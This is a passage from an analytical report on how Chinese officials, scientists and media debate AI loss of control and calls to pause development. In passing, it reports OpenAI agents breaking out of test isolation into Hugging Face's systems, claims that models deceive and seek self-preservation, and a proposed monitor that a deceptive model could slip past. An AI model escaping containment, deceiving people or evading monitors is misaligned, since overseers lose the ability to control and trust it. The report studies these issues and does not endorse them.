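Chinese regulators drew on the incidents more directly. In September, the internet official Wang Lihong and TC260 warned about models that break out of tests into real systems. Their warnings closely match the July case and owe more to it than to anything Xi had said. The leadership's use of the phrase signaled to officials that loss of control was an appropriate subject, while the American laboratories supplied the details. Guo Jiakun was also responding to a question about American warnings when he commented that month.

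### The dialogue with the United States

Diplomacy may also have influenced the official language. Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). By the time of the Shanghai speech, the two governments were preparing their first AI talks under Trump. Lu suggested that AI safety may be one of the few areas where US and Chinese interests overlap, so Xi had a diplomatic reason to raise it that month.

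CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The official dialogue further raises the standing of the Chinese scholars involved, who can now describe their work as support for an agreement between the two heads of state.

On September 25, after another summit, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the name. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

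The difference is considerable for editors looking for approved wording. An incident channel gives them a reason to cover accidents in which AI systems behave in ways nobody intended, especially American ones. But the leadership has not adopted "superintelligence", the word that Huang Tiejun and Zhihu users argued about more than a decade ago. The next exchange between the two governments is due by November.

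## The slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" and calls to pause AI

When Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control in July 2026, he wanted regulators to keep up with AI but did not ask developers to wait for them. Chinese policy advisers express this preference with the slogan 不发展是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity"). People who quote it usually accept that China should work on AI safety, provided the work does not slow AI development.

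### From Party language to AI

Sheehan translates the slogan as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" and calls it a long-standing Party turn of phrase, without saying who first used it or when. The Party made development its top priority in 2002, and from 2014 Xi tried to give security equal weight. The slogan defends the priority on development by treating development as a form of security, so officials who have to balance the two can keep favoring development. This reading is inferred only from the wording, and the slogan may be older than Xi's campaign.

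The company founder Zhou Hongyi applied the idea to AI on March 30, 2023, when he dismissed the pause letter and called failing to develop models like GPT-4 the biggest security risk. By August 2024, Sheehan had found that scholars and policy advisers often used the slogan when discussing AI policy.

The slogan was still in use in October 2026, when it appeared in the headline of Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke. The headline begins with the claim that AI development and safety must go together. Gong thinks people cannot demand absolute safety and stop moving forward. He prefers "agile governance", in which regulators adjust rules quickly, and wants engineers to build ethical principles into their designs.

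These speakers, a company founder, advisers and an academic, all rank well below the leadership. In 2020 the Central Committee adopted the formula of an "integrated approach to development and security", which does not rank one above the other. Anyone who quotes the slogan is therefore taking a side on a question the official wording leaves open.

### The argument and what it assumes

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

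1. *Anquan* includes the country's security as well as the safety of its machines.
2. A country with weaker AI is exposed to countries with stronger AI.
3. Other countries will keep developing AI whatever China does.
4. Slowing down would therefore make China less secure, and no gain in safety could make up for that.

The second step is easy to defend. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in an internet policy magazine. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattack and defense were becoming a contest of AI against AI. He thought such models put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. A country without comparable models would probably find it harder to discover flaws in its own systems before attackers do.

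Development can also help with safety in the narrower sense. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that several people they met around the Shanghai conference complained that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing and more reason to cut corners. These people had an obvious interest in getting more chips, but the point about testing is reasonable.

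The third step assumes that China would stop alone, in which case it would fall behind. But if both countries negotiated a pause and each could verify that the other had slowed down, neither would need to lose ground. A center at Fudan University made this distinction when it analyzed an Anthropic report, noting that the company's proposed pause was conditional and collective, and would not be viable without both the United States and China.

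Americans make the same assumption about China, so each side can cite the other as proof that it has no choice but to keep developing AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an earlier essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen went further. He called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, which is close to an American version of the slogan.

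The last step is the weakest, because the slogan calls one danger the greatest without comparing it with the others. Falling behind the United States would be bad for China, but China might later catch up. A permanent loss of control would leave no such chance, and it would not matter much which country had built the system. Someone who considers that outcome very unlikely can still reasonably put the American threat first, but that judgment depends on an estimate of likelihood that the slogan does nothing to support.

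The slogan's appeal may also depend on how far behind China feels. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technology and economy. In 2023 Zhou based his argument on a two-year gap with GPT-4. That argument should become less persuasive as the gap closes, unless Americans are openly trying to widen it.

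### Red lines, brakes and budgets

The slogan leaves room for quite strong safety measures. Chinese experts have proposed or endorsed several that would restrain AI without stopping routine development.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it would slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response and shutdown controls | A system that has gone wrong | After an accident |
| Red lines, Beijing, March 2024 | Work that would cross an agreed line | When a laboratory gets near the line |
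| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Nothing | At once, unless total budgets grow |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At once, for anyone attempting it |

The first row is the most developed. A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. The abstract of Weng's article on safety thresholds does not mention a halt.

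The budget proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan co-wrote. *Science* published it in May 2024, and Tsinghua's public policy school then posted a full Chinese translation. A company that moved a third of its research spending to safety would have less to spend on making models more capable. The proposal was therefore a call for some slowing, though a minister could still describe it as investment.

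Red lines can also lead to calls for a pause. One red line from the Beijing meeting concerned AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, which seemed a remote prospect in 2024. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI across the industry. If companies let AI do that work without close supervision, anyone who took the red line seriously would have to ask them to stop.

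A Chinese author can therefore recommend an emergency brake with little political risk. It is harder to argue that the emergency has arrived, or that developers should slow down before it does.

### "Better to slow down a bit"

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has argued for slowing down anyway. In October 2025, scientists and public figures around the world signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Zeng discussed the statement with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, and China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* on February 13, 2026. The excerpts do not indicate whether Zeng signed the statement or include the names of any other Chinese signatories.

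Zeng told Peng that developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models. He did not expect this to be enough for superintelligence. Developers now teach models human values largely through people's feedback on the models' answers. He thought this method would probably stop working on a system that surpasses people in every respect. Even a small mismatch between the system's goals and human values could then lead to catastrophe.

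His alternative is for AI to develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, but he did not explain how anyone would check whether it had. He was much clearer that safety should come first, and said developers should not lower their guardrails out of fear that guardrails make a model less capable. He ended by saying it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

This contradicts the slogan almost directly, and a commentator from the Party's main newspaper conducted the interview. But Zeng put his advice in acceptable terms. He praised Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and said that countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development, which readers could take to mean mainly the United States. *China Daily* added that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng had taken similar care in 2023. In the article that his International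 Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance republished, he described the pause letter as a path to healthy development rather than an attempt to impede AI.

### Reactions to Amodei's essay

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. But Amodei also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Chinese readers therefore encountered the argument for slowing down in an essay that also proposed keeping China behind.

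The official response came within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun telling reporters on September 14 that fear-mongering and confrontation served nobody's interest. The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He seems to have objected to Amodei's view of China more than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

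KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin's article appeared on social media on September 13. It came out the day after Amodei's essay, but Chen had probably written it earlier, since it was a magazine article. Loss of control is not among the six risks he lists:

- harm to political security
- more powerful cyberattacks
- leaks of secrets
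- a foreign monopoly on the technology
- disruption of social governance
- changes in warfare

Most of these are about what people, especially foreigners, might do with AI. A minister with these concerns has good reasons to want controls on AI but little reason to want China to slow down.

State media focused on motives. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes a *Global Times* editorial that accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. The editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Amodei had cited the same danger to justify his proposal, and Xi had used the term two months before the editorial.

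*China Daily* thought the companies wanted to hold back Chinese competitors, win favorable policies at home and keep investors excited. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, and saw an opportunity in their planned safety dialogue. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said in *Global Times* that an AI company is worth more once people regard it as strategic infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*.

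Other experts took the danger more seriously. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the State Information Center, said the calls for a slowdown reflected both real anxiety about safety and commercial calculation. In an article republished in HK01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*, he argued that large companies can afford independent audits and constant monitoring, while start-ups may not be able to. Strict standards could therefore protect the companies that propose them. This is a fair criticism of how the rules might be designed, but it does not show that the leading laboratories are moving at a safe speed.

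The most careful reply came from Zheng Youde in the business newspaper Yicai. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng 2026) separates three things he thinks people confuse: what AI systems have already done, how likely they are to do it again outside a test, and what governments should do about it. Zheng accepts that OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems. He concludes that such incidents justify tighter control of this behavior but not a pause on all AI research and applications.

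Amodei had asked only that companies improve the most capable models more slowly, so Zheng was rejecting a broader proposal than Amodei's. Zheng also cites a World Trade Organization projection that AI could raise global output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, to argue that restrictions have economic costs. Much of that gain would presumably come from businesses adopting AI, and they could keep adopting existing models while work at the frontier slowed.

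Still, Zheng criticized Donald Trump and his adviser David Sacks for dismissing the warnings, and recommended American proposals for a hotline and for notifying the other country of serious incidents. His article is substantive debate because he gave reasons throughout, and a reader could disagree with them.

Chinese coverage continued after the initial hostile reaction. On September 19, a contributor to the technology site TMTPost called AI safety urgent in *AI入侵危机的安全深思* (2026), which described the Hugging Face break-in at length. Yicai's editorial *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026) called avoiding loss of control an increasingly open topic and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay. On October 1, after OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, *Science and Technology Daily* asked in a headline whether AI development needed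 to slow down. *People's Daily* Online republished the article, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026).

In January, the WeChat account AI Era had given Amodei a friendlier treatment when it summarized another of his essays on AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes the summary as faithful and earnest, and notes that it called him "gentle and elegant", although he was already a prominent supporter of chip controls. The tone in September may therefore have been harsher partly because officials and state newspapers had responded first. A columnist for Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao observed that some commentators in China had framed the whole argument in terms of a "new AI Cold War".

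### Why so few Chinese experts call for a pause

Censorship explains less than one might expect. Shen (2023) published Zeng's case for a six-month pause in a Party-controlled newspaper, *China Daily* once endorsed a pause, and editors were still publishing articles on the question in October 2026. But these articles all concern a pause by everyone or by American companies, not one by Chinese laboratories alone. Censors may well object to calls for China to stop alone, but editors might also reject them without being ordered to, and few people abroad ask their own country to do so either.

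**Self-restraint** is more plausible, especially for scientists who advise the government. Zeng seems to have chosen his words to keep his audience when he described the pause letter as a path to healthy development. An adviser who recommends a halt risks being accused of endangering national security, while one who recommends better testing can expect a hearing. This would explain why some scientists speak bluntly about extinction but propose rather modest remedies. Self-restraint is difficult to prove, because scientists who honestly prefer modest remedies would write much the same thing.

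**Sincere disagreement** has the most direct evidence. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Lab staff think of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" rather than a godlike one, which gives them no obvious reason to pause.

Several prominent people have also doubted that large models are as good as their promoters claim. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Sun Weimin, the internet regulator's chief engineer, as saying the models were still some way from being real tools for production. These doubts were about the models of the time and may have weakened as the models improved.

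Some scholars object to the reasoning behind proposals for international restraint. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and its effects on the world, and that the Cold War comparison leaves out everyone except the two great powers. They want international cooperation on AI safety, but not a copy of nuclear arms control.

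Others don't expect the competition to depend on who has the most powerful model. The political economist Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, thinks supremacy will depend on data and talent, and that China should win by offering developing countries cheap open-source AI. If he is right, slowing frontier AI development would set China back relatively little, which weakens the case for the slogan. His view also gives him little reason to campaign for a slowdown.

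In the 2023 survey by Zeng's centers, a third of respondents supported a pause. This suggests that disagreement with a pause is real but only partly explains why so few Chinese experts publicly support one. Survey respondents had less to lose than a scientist speaking under his own name. If a third of Chinese experts also supported a pause, we would expect more of them to say so publicly than Zeng and a few other signatories. However, the respondents were not a sample of experts, so the survey is only weak evidence that some people keep their support for a pause to themselves.

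Chinese experts' reactions to Amodei's essay don't test these explanations well, because an expert could reject the essay because of its position on chips without deciding whether AI was moving too fast. In an NPR report carried by KPBS, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants China's help while restricting its access to computing power. An offer that bound both countries equally would make it easier to distinguish Chinese experts who oppose slowing down from those who object only to being told to do so by a competitor.

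## Repeating the official line and arguing about the risk

Repeating an official phrase without adding a claim, evidence or disagreement is ritual affirmation, the opposite of substantive debate. A commentary that Xinhua published on the evening of Xi's Shanghai speech mostly repeats Xi, while Zheng Youde's reply to Amodei gives reasons and criticizes people by name. Both use the word *shikong* (loss of control), so a count of articles containing the word would treat them alike.

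### A four-part test

Four questions separate the two in most cases:

1. Does the author name a way AI could fail?
2. Does the author give evidence or reasons?
3. Does the author disagree with someone readers can identify?
4. Does the author accept a cost, such as slower development?

"AI brings risks" fails the first question, while "a model may hide its abilities during a test" passes. The third is difficult for a Chinese author whose opponent would be an official, so arguing against a foreign law or a colleague should count. Authors who want AI to be both completely safe and developed as fast as possible fail the fourth, because that position avoids the hardest part of the subject.

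A text that passes the first two questions is substantive, and the other two show how far its author is willing to go. The test does not measure whether the author is right or sincere, or how severe the danger is, since an article about a biased hiring program could pass all four questions. Longer texts also have more chances to pass.

### Xinhua's commentary of July 17, 2026

Xinhua published a six-sentence commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the thousand-*li* horse of AI run both fast and steadily"), at 6:12 p.m., about half an hour after the English text of Xi's speech went online. A thousand-*li* horse is a legendary animal that can cover about 500 kilometers in a day.

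| Sentence, in summary | What the writer adds to Xi's speech |
|---|---|
| Let the horse run both fast and steadily | An image, printed in quotation marks |
| Xi made four proposals and contributed Chinese wisdom | Praise |
| The faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control | Nothing, since this is Xi's sentence |
| AI innovation is in an unprecedentedly active period | A claim about progress that few would dispute |
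| "We" must promote open source and applications, and also build laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response | An instruction to carry out Xi's proposals |
| Human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI | The stock phrase "positive energy" |

The word *shikong* (loss of control) appears only once, in the sentence quoted from Xi. The writer does not describe how anyone might lose control, cite an incident or disagree with anybody. The image of a horse that runs both fast and steadily also leaves out any trade-off, because such a horse never has to slow down. In 2023 China's UN ambassador had raised the possibility of the horse running away.

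The commentary therefore fails on all four questions. However, its writer chose to reproduce Xi's sentence on loss of control. The Xinhua feature that was reprinted on July 22 omitted that sentence.

### Fudan University's report on superintelligence

In the same month, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report of nearly 60 pages for a WAIC forum. They argue that superintelligence is changing from an imagined problem into a practical one, and that existing methods of managing AI risk will not be enough to deal with it.

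Yang and colleagues warn that AI agents might copy themselves or flatter their users, and that a superintelligence might know how to preserve itself and act on its own wishes. But they worry most about "spherical risk" (球状风险), an idea based on the work of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He describes people as living inside shared spaces, the smallest of which is the "bubble" between lovers or between mother and child. Yang and colleagues think a chatbot can take one person's place in the bubble and gradually change what the other believes and wants. This danger grows within a relationship, so regulators can't list it in advance as an event with a probability.

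Yang and colleagues rely mainly on the suicide of a 36-year-old American in 2025, after two months of emotional attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. They treat this account as settled, although it is being litigated in his father's lawsuit against Google. Even if the account is accurate, it concerns dependence on an existing product, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

The report is strongest where it criticizes other approaches to AI risk. It disputes the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk, and points out that Europe did not have technical standards for high-risk systems ready in time. It also rejects Google DeepMind's ranking of AI by levels of ability, on the grounds that superintelligence will be a break rather than the next level. It accepts that Concordia AI's method of identifying risks, setting thresholds and then reducing the risks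 works for ordinary AI, but predicts that it will fail for superintelligence. It calls Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed guardrail for AI agents, an idealized solution.

Their alternative is an "Ethicist AI" that stops when it meets a moral conflict it cannot resolve. The system would subtract a reference model's prediction error on each piece of text from its own, add up the differences, and stop once the total exceeded a threshold. A second program would then look for contradictory orders, such as an order to break down a door to save someone and an order never to break into a home. If it could not reconcile them, a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would decide.

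The paper accepts that its method would cause delays for companies and reduce their systems' autonomy. The method might not work, though, because the formula measures how surprised a model is, and a model could deceive people in a familiar situation without being surprised.

The report also departs from official wording. Yang and colleagues insist in one place that humans keep the final decision. Elsewhere they imagine people and superintelligent systems revising a contract together, with one vote each, and write that the future is not about who controls whom. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI remain "always under human control".

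Other passages are more conventional. The paper's stated ultimate aim is to help China become a science and technology power, and it praises a slogan from the research institute of the internet company Tencent. One table lists value alignment, along with privacy, among the problems that engineers can solve and that would not cause a social crisis, which would astonish many safety researchers.

Official policy seems to have affected the report's emphasis more than its subject. It says that the measures on AI ethics reviews that ten government departments issued in 2026 made it urgent to put ethics into practice. But in April 2025 the team had already published a report on superintelligence, which it called a "minority report".

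### Scientists and journalists

Andrew Yao's warning of June 2025 is harder to judge because it is so short. MIRI, an American institute that opposes building superintelligence, quotes him from the South China Morning Post as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Yao also asked for attention to "existential risks". He names a specific failure that regulators could test for. But he gives no evidence, names no opponent and mentions no trade-off in the quotation, so by itself it satisfies only the first question.

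Chinese readers could find some of the evidence elsewhere. On June 5, almost three weeks before the newspaper's report on Yao, Fortune China's *AI教父:AI模型已出现欺骗、撒谎等危险行为* (2025) covered Bengio's claim that leading models were already showing deception, cheating and self-preservation. Bengio was starting LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to build the "Scientist AI" that the Fudan team later criticized.

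Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell were more specific at their April 2026 meeting in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarizes the statement that participants signed. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. Anyone can check that prediction in the spring of 2027, so it is more useful to the debate than a general warning. However, it concerns people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control.

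State-run newspapers have also printed real arguments about the risk, often by interviewing or quoting foreigners. After WAIC in 2025, two reporters for the Chinese edition of Global Times wrote a feature on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that if a digital superintelligence wanted to take control, people very probably could not stop it. They also reported that Russell did not want machines to replace people. The reporters did not need an official phrase to introduce the subject, because Hinton had just raised it in Shanghai.

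### Companies and ordinary users

Company statements tend to do best on the fourth question and worst on the third. The safety teams and tests that companies promised in December 2024 cost money, although each company can decide how much to spend. A company has little reason to criticize a regulator or describe how its own product could become dangerous. The Tencent slogan in the Fudan report, roughly "reassure people and enlarge what they can do", contains no such criticism or description.

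The best evidence about ordinary users is still Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample of Zhihu posts, which ends in 2020. Many of those users named a way AI could fail, but they took it from a film.

More recent examples concern products people already use. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a Chinese feminist group that drew attention to tutorials circulating openly on Chinese social media for making sexually explicit deepfakes. The group said its attempts to report the images had failed. Its complaint easily passes the first two questions and arguably the third, because it was about how platforms enforce their rules. Feng Ji, the founder of a video game developer, wrote online that AI video tools would pose "unprecedented challenges" to intellectual property law. These are isolated examples, and neither is about loss of control.

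### Whether Chinese and Western concerns are converging

Foreign analysts disagree about whether Chinese and Western views on AI safety are converging. China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were imagining a convergence, and named Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and Jack Clark as people who held the opposing view. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had seen a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in both countries, and cited the December 2024 commitments.

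China Media Project reported that ten of the 17 companies that signed had also contributed to the internet regulator's standards of March 2025. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to those standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet when asked one of the sample questions, its model replied that Taiwan has had no "democratization process".

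China Media Project concludes that when Chinese companies promise "safety", they probably mean a Party-led system that puts political security first. It adds that some Western definitions of catastrophic AI risk include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate public opinion. Under those definitions, what a Chinese regulator calls safety is part of the risk.

The overlap in people is good evidence that companies cannot separate safety from censorship, but weaker evidence that they care only about censorship. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so the same person can evidently work on both.

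The other side has gained evidence since then, above all from Xi's speech. MIRI's memo of July 2026 collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists to show that they want to coordinate. At an April 2026 panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, Zeng Yi said there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and Xue Lan called existing agreements on AI fragmented. But the memo is bound to look encouraging because it collects encouraging statements, and MIRI treats a scientist's warning much like a minister's diplomacy.

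Visitors to WAIC in 2026 came back with different impressions, even in a single publication. In their joint account, Graylin and colleagues include three assessments:

- **Alvin Wang Graylin** found that regulators were still focused on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. Developers, for whom safety meant compliance, already considered the rules burdensome. He expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support in China, and thought cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks was more realistic.
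- **Paul Triolo** called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". He thought the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to expand from public safety and social stability to include loss of control. An AI safety researcher at the conference joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".
- **Kristy Loke**, who studies China's AI governance, thought Xi's distinction between risks inside and outside AI systems overlapped with Western concerns about control, misalignment and misuse.

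Graylin was mainly describing what regulators enforce and what companies do, while Triolo was describing Xi's words and the safety research community, so both can be right. Triolo gives an example of the gap between safety research and enforcement. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the institution in China most technically capable of evaluating advanced models, and reports that it increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem. But he found little public evidence that it can require companies to hand over models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them.

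Graylin's account is also the more direct test of China Media Project's argument, because he visited a year later, after Xi's speech had begun to circulate. What he saw suggests that official language about loss of control has so far changed faster than official practice. It does not mean that regulators will ignore Xi, since they could hardly have changed their methods within days.

### Cover and crowding out

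Ritual text, like the stock phrases it repeats, can protect other people who publish on the same subject. A provincial editor who wants to run an article on models that resist being shut down can cite Xinhua's commentary and argue that the subject is already approved. The commentary is probably better for this purpose than the Fudan report because nobody can object to anything in it, whereas an editor who cited the report would have to explain why machines should have a vote.

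The evidence that people use such commentaries for protection is mostly indirect, since few authors would admit that they needed it. Using them may also limit what an author can argue. The official image of the horse includes the requirement that it run fast, so an author who repeats it will find it awkward to conclude that developers should slow down.

Repetition can also spread an idea before anyone explains it. In March 2026, *The Star* reported that Xi had told a recent meeting of Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". The article does not give his Chinese words, but some version of the warning was public three months before *Qiushi* printed the January speech containing *shikong*.

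Official reassurance can discourage debate if it persuades people that someone else has already dealt with the danger. Some Chinese parents told reporters they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful. Repeated official claims that AI is "safe and controllable" give such parents less reason to ask what those claims are based on.

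Censorship affects debate more directly. The Star reports that posts about self-driving vehicle crashes attracted wide attention before censors removed some of them. Such posts can include details and a photograph of a failure, so deleting them removes the kind of evidence that debate needs. State media have also compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. These cases concern Chinese products and jobs, not loss of control.

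None of this proves that a particular commentary displaced a particular argument. An experiment could at least show whether people react differently when the government, rather than a scientist, describes a risk. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides raw data from one such experiment with 635 Chinese adults, recruited through an online panel in April 2026. Participants read about a visible or an invisible AI risk from one of six sources, including governments, scientists, AI companies and AI itself. The experimenters measured trust in AI before and after, as well as fear of AI. If the government's version raised trust while the scientists' version raised fear, that would support the idea that official warnings reassure people.

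### What surveys find

Most people in China seem to like AI, so published arguments are a poor guide to public opinion there. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, which The Star cites, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45 percent of Americans considered AI more beneficial than harmful. In a University College London survey that the South China Morning Post (2026) covered, fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

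These surveys cover AI in general, so someone who uses a helpful chatbot every day can answer favorably while still fearing a more powerful system. Questions about extreme risk are rarer, but *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) includes several. It surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, three months before the Third Plenum.

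| Question or statement | Agree or support | Disagree or oppose |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80% | 7.5% |
| "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% |
| Worldwide pause on large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 25.7% | 60.7% |
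| AI machines could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

Half of the students expected AI to surpass people, but only about a sixth worried that it might threaten humanity. When Corvino and Li asked about the likely causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked AI last in a similar survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, so the ranking is not unique to China.

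About 35 percent of the students supported a pause, more than their optimism would suggest and nearly the same share as in the 2023 questionnaire by Zeng's centers. Since two quite different samples gave similar results, it seems likely that a sizable minority of educated Chinese people favored a pause. In American polls, 51 to 61 percent supported one.

Students at China's two most prestigious universities do not represent the country, and they may have been careful about what they said. Corvino and Li recruited them on campus message boards and paid them through WeChat, which meant collecting their account IDs. Agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI was also the politically safe answer. Yet when asked which AI risk concerned them most, 26.6 percent chose surveillance or loss of privacy, more than chose any other risk. Students who were only trying to please the authorities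 would probably not have given that answer. Existential risk was the second most common choice.

Asterisk gives another reason not to take cheerful answers at face value. It argues that optimism and fear can look identical from the outside among the many Chinese people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who remembers those layoffs might be enthusiastic about AI partly because they fear what happens to people who fail to keep up with it.

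## Earlier issues opened to debate by Chinese leaders: air pollution and public health

Xi Jinping did not speak publicly about AI loss of control until July 2026, so it is too early to know how far the discussion will go or how long it will last. Air pollution is an older and much better documented case. In seven years, the government went from publishing very little about it to running a national campaign against it, and then censors removed the most popular film on the subject. Public health debates have opened and narrowed in similar ways, usually faster.

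| Date | Step | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The US Embassy in Beijing starts publishing readings of fine particles | A foreign government |
| October 2011 – March 2012 | Weibo users demand that officials measure the particles too | The public |
| January – March 2012 | Beijing publishes trial data and the State Council revises the national standard | The public, with the government responding |
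| January 2013 | Real-time data from 74 cities coincide with severe smog, and press coverage jumps | The government, helped by the weather |
| March 2014 | Premier Li Keqiang declares a "war on pollution" | The press and public, more than a year earlier |
| February – March 2015 | Chai Jing releases "Under the Dome", and censors remove it | A journalist opened the debate and the Party narrowed it |

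### The embassy's readings and the online campaign

PM2.5 refers to particles 2.5 microns or less across, small enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs. From 2000 the environment ministry published a daily pollution index for major cities, but the index left out PM2.5. The US embassy's hourly figures, posted on Twitter, often contradicted the official reports. According to a leaked American cable, Chinese diplomats complained in 2009 that the readings were causing confusion and undesirable "social consequences".

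China blocked Twitter that year, but Weibo users copied the numbers. Official outlets kept calling the haze fog. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that newspapers and the national weather service blamed dense fog for widespread flight delays and cancellations on November 27, 2011, when satellite measurements showed extreme pollution. State television did the same about a week later.

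By then the public campaign was well under way. That month the Beijing property developer Pan Shiyi asked his seven million Weibo followers whether China needed a stricter air-quality standard, according to MCLC's *air pollution activists*, a January 2012 press article on an academic mailing list. The Ecologist's *Blue Skies or Little White Lies?* reports that tens of thousands of people supported more accurate measurements in his poll. One activist demanded that Beijing either publish PM2.5 levels or give every resident a gas mask. Small environmental groups also organized volunteers to measure the air and post the results online.

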